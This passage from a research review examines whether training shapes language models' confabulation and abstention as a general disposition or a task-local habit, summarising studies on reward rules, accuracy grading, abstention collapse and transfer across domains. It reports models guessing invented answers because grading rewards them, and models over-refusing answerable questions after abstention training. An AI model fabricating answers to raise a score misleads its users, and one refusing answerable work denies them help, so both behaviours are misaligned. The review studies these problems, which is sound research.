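The first two terms in the brackets are the average reward for answering. The last term pulls v back toward the original model's value, v<sub>0</sub>, with strength β. Because the same network handles every question, losses on hard questions also lower v for easy ones. If each question had its own v, it would stay high for easy questions, because answering them earns reward.

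The factor g(1 − g) explains why the model doesn't recover quickly. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both the reward for answering and the pull toward the original model become about 250 times weaker. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps before rising again.

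*KARL* (2026) also reports an "abstention collapse" with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports one in school mathematics, where a penalty of four times the break-even level led a small model to decline even the problems it had always solved.

A collapse isn't inevitable. Kang and colleagues' models kept answering familiar questions, and *TruthRL* kept a moderate rate of abstention with the same rewards as *KARL*. Che and colleagues designed their mixture so that always answering was a losing strategy. Their model also had to use its first word to either answer or refuse, so the results might differ for refusals in free text.

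Still, the control is good evidence that willingness to answer can be a single setting shared across questions, so that fine-tuning on questions the model can't answer also changes how willing it is to answer ones it can. That is what a general disposition would look like on a small scale. But all the questions were short and factual, so the setting may be shared only among questions of that kind.

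Better incentives don't necessarily teach a model to use its internal information about whether its answers are right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, stated a required confidence level in each prompt and trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning. Matching the penalty for errors to that level brought no consistent gain over a fixed penalty. On TriviaQA, a separate copy of the model trained only to judge whether each answer was right did better than a filter based on the original model's confidence. It let through 31% of answers instead of 20%, and 14.5% of those were wrong instead of 23%. The training runs were short, so longer ones might have done better.

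### The tests stay close to the training data

Read literally, Kang and colleagues' formula describes a general disposition, because it predicts the same blind guess for all unfamiliar prompts. A model that learned to abstain on obscure trivia should also abstain on an obscure drug interaction. But they drew their test questions from the same source as the training questions so that only familiarity would vary. Their results therefore show that developers can set the blind guess for one kind of question, but showing that it spreads to other kinds would require testing abstention in new domains.

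Other work suggests that the fallback may depend on more than familiarity. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, so it hadn't learned to abstain whenever it lacked an answer. It may have learned from the contrast between the two halves to refuse only when it saw the instruction.

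Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, tested how the effect of training on unfamiliar facts changes as test questions become less like the training questions, though they measured accuracy, not abstention. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on known facts and another on unknown facts. At early stopping, the copy trained on known facts was more accurate by 12 points on questions like those in training, 9 on other questions from the same dataset, 4 on a different set of factual questions, and less than 1 on MMLU. MMLU differs in both subject and format, so either could explain the last drop. The 12-point gap shrank to about 2 when the researchers put a few solved examples before each question.

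After fine-tuning, Becker and colleagues' model was also more cautious outside its training data, on biographies and on UnknownBench, a separate test of refusal. But its training data were general requests on many subjects, so the result doesn't show that training on a single subject would generalize as widely.

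## Does rewarding answers in one domain increase fabrication in others?

Developers train many current models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. These problems contain few facts about people, medicine or law. If a model invents more answers about those subjects after such training, the reward has affected its behavior beyond mathematics and code.

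### Why accuracy scores favor guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers encourage confabulation by how they grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Under this rule, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has some chance of being right.

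The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

Test scores matter even when they aren't used as a training reward, because developers use them to choose between methods and model versions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this cut wrong answers from 44 to 14 per hundred questions. But right answers also fell, from 49 to 42, so a developer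 who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that pre-training leaves a model guessing at many facts. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect a newly pre-trained model's rate of false answers to be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such facts, but accuracy scores give developers little reason to train it that way.

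When nearly every test uses the same scoring rule, a model could learn a separate guessing habit for each subject and still appear to have a general disposition to guess. To tell the two apart, researchers have to reward answers in one subject and test the model in another.

### The threshold that a penalty creates

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points for answering, so it should answer only when

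$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. Ordinary accuracy grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. Kang and colleagues' reward experiment used the same logic with different numbers.

Developers can create the same threshold without penalizing wrong answers if they give t points for abstaining, since answering then scores p points on average and abstaining scores t. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

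Rewarding a model for abstaining during training can change its behavior abruptly. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on grade-school mathematics with one fixed reward for "I don't know" and another for a correct answer. When the average reward for answering was sufficiently lower than the reward for abstaining, the model ended up abstaining on at least 80% of the problems. This never happened when answering had the higher average reward from the start. Che and colleagues also report a collapse into abstention, which they present as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A scoring rule that ranks finished models sensibly may still produce a poor model when developers use it for training.

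### From competition mathematics to questions about aliens

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, directly tested whether rewarding answers in mathematics leads to more invented answers in other domains. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems. Two were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, and two were instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

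The researchers added a sentence to every problem telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Their reward rule was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a correct answer to a solvable problem,}\\ 1 & \text{for "I don't know" on an unsolvable problem,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the ordinary version of the training, every problem was solvable, so abstaining never earned a reward, despite the added sentence, while even a poor guess sometimes did.

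Song and colleagues then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. The first has 600 math word problems from the UMWP dataset, and the second has 246 altered math competition problems. The third, SelfAware, has 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

After training, refusal rates fell in all four models on all three tests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterward. On SelfAware, the four models refused between 1% and 16% of questions after training. None of the training problems resembled SelfAware's questions about aliens, so the drop in refusals had spread to a new domain.

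The size of this effect is less certain. Averaged over the three tests, the models refused at most about 20% of the questions before the training, so their refusal rate could not fall far. Song and colleagues also counted a refusal only when the model gave "I don't know" as its final answer, in the box that mathematical models use for results. A reply that explained why nobody can locate all aliens, without using that phrase, would not count as a refusal. Some of the drop might therefore have occurred because the models phrased their replies differently.

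### One unanswerable problem in ten

The opposite intervention had a much larger effect. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and left the rest of the training the same. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create the unanswerable problems by altering real ones, for example by deleting a necessary condition or making it vague.

In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must identify it from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so it no longer has a single answer. A model given ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while the same model trained with unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

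In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with 10% unanswerable problems. The last column is a simple average over five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, altered competition problems | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
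| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

In the three larger models, refusals rose about as much on the factual questions as on the mathematical ones. If the habit were task-local, refusals would have risen less on the factual questions. The smallest model barely learned to refuse mathematical questions, yet its refusals on SelfAware more than doubled. It learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

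Accuracy fell modestly when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. On grade-school problems, the models lost between 0 and 5 points. The largest losses, 3 to 10 points, came on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions set, which has only 40 problems. Accuracy fell further when the proportion of unanswerable problems was higher. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

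Some of that loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked by hand 300 of the problems that o3-mini had altered and judged 87% of them properly unanswerable. For many of the others, training may have rewarded "I don't know" even though the problem still had a solution.

### Learned caution or a learned reply?

Song and colleagues conclude that their models learned to reason about their own uncertainty and to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The reward rule makes a narrower lesson more likely. Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and p the chance that its answer would be right if the problem were solvable. Answering then earns (1 − q)p on average and abstaining earns q, so the model should abstain when

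$$q > (1-q)\,p.$$

If the model can see that a problem is solvable, q is zero and the model should guess however small p is. The rule rewards it for noticing that something is wrong with a question, but not for admitting that it can't answer a solvable one. SelfAware tests much the same skill, since a careful reader can tell from a question about where all the aliens are that nobody knows the answer. Questions about an obscure person's birthplace give no such clue, and models confabulate most often on questions like these.

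A further reason for caution is that every training question included a sentence inviting the model to say "I don't know", so the models may have learned to abstain only when they see that invitation. In an earlier experiment on short and long answers, a model stopped abstaining on unanswerable questions once the researchers removed a similar instruction. Song and colleagues' models may depend less on the wording, but showing that would require a test without the invitation.

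Their factual test also contained no answerable questions. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. The mathematics scores show that the model did not refuse every mathematics question, but it could have begun to decline factual questions that it used to answer correctly.

Over-refusal of this kind would undermine the claim that the models had learned to recognize what they don't know, but not the evidence for transfer. If training only on mathematics made a model reluctant to answer all factual questions, its cutoff for answering would apply to both subjects, as a general disposition predicts. Researchers would need to test the same models on answerable factual questions too, to see whether the cutoff had shifted or the models had become better at telling which questions they could answer.

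### How a reward for one question can change another

Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis suggests a way for training on mathematics to affect factual questions. They studied models that have to choose between two verdicts, such as calling a computer program correct or buggy. Let x<sub>j</sub> be the log-odds of one verdict on question j. For a small training step, the change in it is approximately

$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i\,\langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j \rangle.$$

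Here η is the learning rate, the sum runs over the training questions, and P<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the rewards on question i favor that verdict. The gradient ∇x<sub>i</sub> lists how much a small change to each parameter would change the verdict on question i. The inner product of two gradients is large when the same parameters move both verdicts in the same direction, and zero when changing one verdict does not affect the other.

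If the two verdicts are "answer" and "abstain", the formula can express both hypotheses about confabulation. If confabulation is a general disposition, the inner products between mathematics problems and medical questions would be large and positive. If it is task-local, they would be near zero, and rewarding answers in mathematics would have little or no effect on answers about medicine.

The researchers measured these products only within single tasks, where the effect on other questions was substantial. They rewarded two models for finding bugs and, at a lower rate, for calling a program correct. When the average reward for a bug report was about three times that for calling a program correct, the models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy. Measuring these products between mathematics and factual questions would test generality more directly than a refusal rate does.

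### What each stage of training does to abstention

Song and colleagues used one factual test, whereas *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The rest omit a necessary fact or leave the user's intent unclear. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

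The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out a problem with the question, without requiring a fixed phrase. A small Llama model made these judgments and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstentions on answerable questions were generally rare.

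They used Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, to see at which stages abstention rises and falls.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Change in abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | Rises on most kinds of question, but falls sharply when a question lacks necessary details |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses, one marked as better | Rises on most kinds of question |
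| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics and instructions that a program can check | Falls |

Abstention fell in the last stage, which supports Song and colleagues' result with different models, questions and scoring. The gains in the first stage are harder to interpret because the Tülu training data include examples from one of the benchmark's sources, but that overlap can't explain the later fall.

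Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B was built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects on which such models train most. They often made up the information missing from a question and then solved the problem correctly from there.

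Both models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, although many researchers cite this drop as an effect of reinforcement learning. The stronger model was trained with reinforcement learning, and its habits may have carried over, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reward from that of imitating long, confident solutions. The Tülu comparison is better evidence about reward because it isolates the reinforcement learning stage.

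Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on the UMWP word problems. The same setting had mixed effects in OpenAI's o1. A system prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless refusals. This suggests that after reasoning training, the models could still recognize many of the questions they should not answer.

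The benchmark also provides evidence against a single disposition. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since their training. Models did best on questions with no known answer, the kind in SelfAware, so transfer to SelfAware is an easier test than transfer to false premises or missing medical details would be.

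### Is reinforcement learning itself to blame?

Later papers agree that rewarding only correct answers can reduce abstention, but dispute how far the problem extends to reinforcement learning in general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning systematically lowers abstention, but it cites Song and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also describes a study in which supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together reduced hallucination, while either one alone tended to increase it.

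*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models guessed less after training with a different reward, which favored correct answers, correct abstentions and reasoning without redundant steps. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. Some of the training questions came from AbstentionBench itself, so the experiment is stronger evidence that developers can avoid the loss of abstention than that this reward would reduce guessing on new subjects.

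Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and then tested it on factual questions. They first stated a confidence threshold t in each problem and applied Kalai and colleagues' penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. This worked poorly because the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where there was no penalty for guessing wrong.

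They had more success when the model stated its confidence along with each answer. If c is the stated confidence and v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, one of their rewards was

$$R = 2cv - c^2.$$

If a model states confidence c in an answer whose true probability of being right is p, its average reward is 2cp − c², which equals p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so the reward favors accurate confidence. The maximum, p², rises with p, so the reward also still favors solving the problem.

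On SimpleQA, the model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it had never trained on factual questions and knew far fewer of the answers. Wu and colleagues describe this as a transferable skill. But a model that gets most questions wrong can be well calibrated just by reporting low confidence nearly every time. The comparison with larger models also doesn't show how much the training on mathematics contributed to the model's calibration.

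Even if the skill transfers, it is a skill of judging answers. The researchers added abstention afterward by discarding every answer whose confidence fell below a chosen cutoff. The result fits the intermediate view that a model has a shared estimate of what it knows but needs a separate rule for acting on it.

Steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it responds, reduced false answers much less on factual questions than in mathematics. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of this method on 16 models. At the best setting, false answers to unanswerable questions fell by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in computer code, but by only 0.4 on factual questions, where just four models improved. Steering differs from training, so this result doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, but it is a reason not to assume that whatever controls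 refusal in mathematics also controls it elsewhere.

### Do newer models still guess?

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study included four reasoning models from late 2025. The table gives the models' results on SimpleQA, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, first when the question doesn't mention a penalty and then when it states the scoring rule.

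| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 14 |

Three of the four models almost never abstained unless the question gave them a reason to. All four scored better once they knew the rule, so part of their guessing was a default that stating the rule could change. They remained overconfident, though. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, every model scored below zero, worse than if it had abstained on every question.

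Models from late 2026 differ more widely. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Carbon rarely did, so a capable model doesn't have to guess often. We can't tell from these figures how much reinforcement learning contributed to either result, because developers combine it with other training that may reward or discourage abstention. Measuring its contribution would require testing the same model before and after its training on mathematics and code, using both answerable and unanswerable factual questions.

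## Does training a model to say "I don't know" carry over to new domains?

The claim that admitting ignorance is a general ability comes largely from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. They trained three models to state whether they were sure of their answers, and concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. If so, training a model to say "I don't know" about geography should also make it confabulate less about medicine.

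If a model abstains more often on new subjects, that isn't enough to show that the training carries over, because the model could just be less willing to answer. The test also needs questions that the model can answer.

### How R-Tuning works

Zhang and colleagues had the original model answer every training question once. They labeled a question "certain" if the answer was right and "uncertain" if it was wrong. Each training example then paired the question with its correct answer, whichever label it had, and added a follow-up question about whether the model was sure it had answered accurately from its own knowledge. The response to the follow-up was "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.

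The training used two datasets, with about half of the domains in each held out. ParaRel has short factual questions, and its 31 domains are types of fact, such as birthplace or citizenship. MMLU's domains are 57 subjects, so its held-out questions test the model on new subjects in the same multiple-choice format.

Their main measure, average precision, ranks a model's answers from most to least confident:

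$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k} (R_{k+1} - R_k)\,P_k.$$

Here P<sub>k</sub> is the share of the k most confident answers that are correct, and R<sub>k</sub> is the share of all correct answers that are among those k. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the same as the model's accuracy. The table gives scores on the held-out domains. The comparison model had ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, and its confidence is the probability it assigned to its answer.

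| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning scores higher than the ordinary model in four of the six comparisons, but by more than three points only with the largest model. Its 13-point lead on ParaRel is due mostly to the ordinary model's score, which fell by 14 points between 7 and 13 billion parameters while R-Tuning's rose by less than 3. The ordinary model's accuracy barely changed, from 43% to 42%, so its confidence must have become a worse guide to which answers were right.

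### Part of the skill carries over

A variant of R-Tuning gives clearer evidence. It replaces the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is impossible to know", so the model either answers or abstains. Zhang and colleagues report the share of questions it answered, a, and the original model's accuracy on those questions, w, and on the whole test, t. If we count a question as known when the original model got it right, the shares of known and unknown questions that the trained model answered are

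$$H = \frac{a\,w}{t}, \qquad F = \frac{a\,(1-w)}{1-t}.$$

These give the discrimination measure d′ on ParaRel.

| Model | Known answered, trained domains | Unknown answered, trained domains | Known answered, held-out domains | Unknown answered, held-out domains | d′, trained → held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 88% | 20% | 63% | 31% | 2.0 → 0.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 84% | 20% | 51% | 16% | 1.9 → 1.0 |
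| LLaMA 13B | 83% | 16% | 60% | 14% | 1.9 → 1.3 |

All three models could still distinguish known from unknown facts of a new type, though less well, and the largest model kept the most of this ability. Over-refusal was much higher on the held-out domains, where the models declined 37% to 49% of the questions they had answered correctly before training, compared with 12% to 17% on the trained domains.

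On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter model had a d′ of about 0.6 on the trained subjects and 0.7 on the held-out ones. It separated known from unknown questions no worse on new subjects, but it did so weakly on both. Some of the questions counted as "known" were lucky guesses among four options, which lowers the measured d′.

These results fit a modest version of the meta-skill claim. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that abstention learned through instruction tuning does not transfer reliably across domains and model settings. Feng and colleagues instead propose having several models cooperate or compete to find gaps in one another's knowledge, a method that needs no held-out dataset.

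The disagreement depends partly on what researchers count as success. Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on three sets of unanswerable questions, including SelfAware. R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of the questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. But like Song and colleagues' factual test, these tests left out answerable questions, so they didn't measure how often the models refused questions they should have answered.

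### Missing knowledge and unanswerable questions

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports a rerun of R-Tuning on Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers trained the model on general, medical and science questions, then tested it on three new datasets that included answerable questions. The model said it didn't know on 87% to 94% of those.

Their own method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, replaces the single attempt at each training question with five. If s is the share of those attempts that are right, the example's weight in training is

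$$w = \frac{5s+1}{6}.$$

A fact the model never gets right therefore counts one-sixth as much as a fact it always gets right. For each question with a score of zero, the researchers also add a marker meaning "I don't know" after the correct answer. The table shows how often each trained model used the marker on the new datasets.

| Test set | R-Tuning, answerable | R-Tuning, unanswerable | Knowledge-weighted, answerable | Knowledge-weighted, unanswerable |
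|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 94% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| RefuNQ | 88% | 95% | 47% | 67% |
| SelfAware | 87% | 78% | 42% | 16% |

The high rates on answerable questions are only partly over-refusal, because a small model doesn't know most of the answers. The published figures imply that, on SelfAware's answerable questions, the knowledge-weighted model marked 17% of its right answers and 53% of its wrong ones, while R-Tuning marked 71% and 94%. Both pairs give a d′ of about 1.0, so on this test the new method moved the cutoff without improving discrimination. On RefuNQ, it improved d′ slightly, from 0.8 to 1.0.

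This is fairly good evidence that discrimination carried over. The knowledge-weighted model's d′ was between 0.8 and 1.4 on its three training datasets, so it recognized its own errors about as well on new factual questions. But the researchers didn't compare this with the untrained model's confidence, which might also have distinguished right from wrong answers on the new questions.

On SelfAware, the same model did worse than chance at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It expressed doubt about 42% of the answerable questions and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. A likely reason is that the training data taught the model to recognize when it lacked a fact, which is a different judgment from recognizing that a question can't be answered. SelfAware's unanswerable questions often concern philosophy, opinion or the future, and a model can reply fluently to those without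 trying to recall a fact.

The three larger models that Song and colleagues trained on unanswerable math problems refused most of these questions. Abstention can therefore carry over to a distant subject when the reason for abstaining stays the same, but fail on another set of short general questions when the reason changes.

### A reward that separates errors from abstentions

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used a reward that scores correct answers, abstentions and errors differently. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples from 12 of AbstentionBench's datasets, covering subjects from biology to ethics. They then applied reinforcement learning on Song and colleagues' mathematics problems, about 30% of which are unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

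| Response | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable problem | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a correct account of what is wrong | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without one | −1 | 0.3 |

Like Song and colleagues' reward, this one trains the model to detect faulty questions rather than gaps in its own knowledge. It encourages guessing on answerable problems even more strongly, because the model loses a point for answering "I don't know" but loses nothing for a wrong answer.

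Even so, the training affected the model's answers to some questions about obscure facts. Liang and colleagues tested the model on three held-out sets of multiple-choice questions with the "I don't know" option removed. One set, PopQA, covers people and things ranging from famous to obscure, and another covers Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India.

| Test set | Refuses answerable questions | Refuses unanswerable questions | d′ |
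|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 9% → 12% | 36% → 61% | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| MMLU | 5% → 3% | 15% → 15% | 0.6 → 0.9 |
| Carnatic music | 35% → 39% | 40% → 46% | 0.1 → 0.2 |

On PopQA, the model became more cautious and better at choosing when to abstain. On Carnatic music, it mostly became more cautious about everything. On MMLU, it still answered about 85% of the unanswerable questions, and the apparent gain in d′ came from a 2-point drop in needless refusals. A general disposition would have produced a more even change.

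Liang and colleagues also report large improvements on a test of eight domains, where refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 68%. The questions come from the same sources as the training data, so this isn't a test of new domains. The researchers describe the gains as largest in mathematics, which is true of accuracy on answerable questions (up 25 points). But refusals of unanswerable questions rose more in reading comprehension (74 points) than in mathematics (62 points). In world knowledge, needless refusals nearly doubled, from 22% to 39%.

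### What mathematics alone can teach

In a control experiment that is more informative about transfer, Liang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on 12 datasets and trained the original model only with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On the same eight-domain test, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 65%, while needless refusals fell from 19% to 12.5%. About a third of the unanswerable questions in the test are about mathematics. Even if the model refused all of those, it must still have refused nearly half of the others, compared with about a tenth before training.

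This was a real improvement in discrimination, with d′ rising from below zero to about 1.5. The model fine-tuned on the 12 datasets without reinforcement learning reached only about 1.0. However, the mathematics-only model had not learned to explain its refusals. It both refused and correctly identified the problem on only 9% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55% for the fully trained model.

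The original model may already have been able to spot many unanswerable questions. With five worked mathematics problems in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, it refused 59% of the unanswerable questions in the eight-domain test. Needless refusals rose only from 19% to 23%. A mathematics example in a prompt can't teach a model to recognize missing information in medicine and biology, so it probably led the model to use an ability it already had. This supports the intermediate view that a model has a shared signal but needs to learn when to act on it.

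Penalizing needless refusals changed how readily the model refused more than how well it distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Without the penalty, the fully trained model refused 82% of unanswerable questions and 36% of answerable ones. With it, the rates were 68% and 20%. In both cases, d′, which measures how well the model distinguished the two kinds of question, was about 1.3. A penalty can therefore reduce over-refusal, but in this experiment it reduced appropriate refusals by a similar amount.

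As with Song and colleagues' models, every prompt invited this one to say "I don't know", so it might not abstain without the invitation.

### Can training make the judgment less portable?

The models in these studies could already judge, to some extent, whether a question was answerable before they were trained to do so. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared that existing ability with a trained one. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and a question, and asked it whether the passage contained enough information to answer. They used four datasets, two of which were versions of the same one. Half of the questions in each dataset were unanswerable.

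Two of their methods trained the model to judge whether a question was answerable, one by adding a small set of weights (LoRA) and the other by adding a small network that edits the model's internal activity. A third left the model unchanged and scored new questions using the difference between its average internal activity on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones. As a baseline, the researchers asked the model whether each question was answerable.

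| Method | Correct decisions, same dataset | Correct decisions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the unchanged model | 71% | 71% |
| Score from the unchanged model's activity | 83% | 80% |
| Trained network that edits activity | 84% | 68% |
| Trained LoRA weights | 91% | 69% |

The trained versions did best on the data they had learned from, but on new datasets they did slightly worse than simply asking. Three other models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern.

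The comparison puts the trained methods at a disadvantage. Luo, He and colleagues reset the third method's cutoff to the middle of its scores for each new dataset, which works well because exactly half of the questions are unanswerable. The trained methods kept the cutoffs they had learned. The share of correct decisions therefore doesn't show whether they ranked the new questions poorly or ranked them well but used the wrong cutoff.

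Some of the loss probably comes from learning cues that exist in only one dataset. The LoRA weights trained on the RepLiQA dataset were right 99.7% of the time on that dataset but averaged only 63% on the other three, the worst transfer of the four. The nearly perfect score may mean that the model learned a shortcut, such as a typical difference in style between RepLiQA's answerable and unanswerable questions.

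This experiment tested abstention when a passage lacks the answer, so it can't show that abstention would transfer as badly when the model itself lacks the knowledge. It does show that a model can have a signal that transfers across domains and still learn a narrow rule based on it.

### Changing 2.5% of the training data

Luo, Wang and colleagues traced abstention to individual training examples, and then tested how far changing those examples would spread. They measured a model's tendency to abstain, f, by the log-probability it gave to abstentions on 300 questions. Most of these had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They then estimated how much each training example z affected that tendency:

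$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

The two gradients measure how f and the training loss on z change with the model's parameters, and H is the curvature of the overall training loss at the current parameters. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would make the model abstain more. In one example with a negative score, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the training answer compared them confidently.

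The researchers chose 1,600 examples with extreme scores from a set of 64,000 general instruction examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their responses with statements of ignorance clearly increased abstention in all four models, and did so more than making the same replacement in 1,600 random examples.

The increase came mainly from the models becoming less willing to answer. Replacing the responses to the most negatively scored examples made OLMo 2 7B abstain on 63% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%. But the share of its abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%. Its accuracy in choosing whether to abstain stayed at 70% across all questions, because extra abstentions on answerable questions offset the gain on unanswerable ones. Results were similar in the other three models.

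Abstention rose most on the two kinds of question that the researchers had used to choose the examples. It rose much less on questions about opinions and questions that lacked necessary details. On questions that lacked details, the chosen examples often worked less well than random ones.

The random replacements had a smaller but more even effect across the kinds of question. That makes sense if the training questions answered with "I don't know" shape when a model abstains. A model trained on varied examples would then be less likely to tie abstention to one kind of question than a model trained on similar ones.

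### Model size and mixed training tasks

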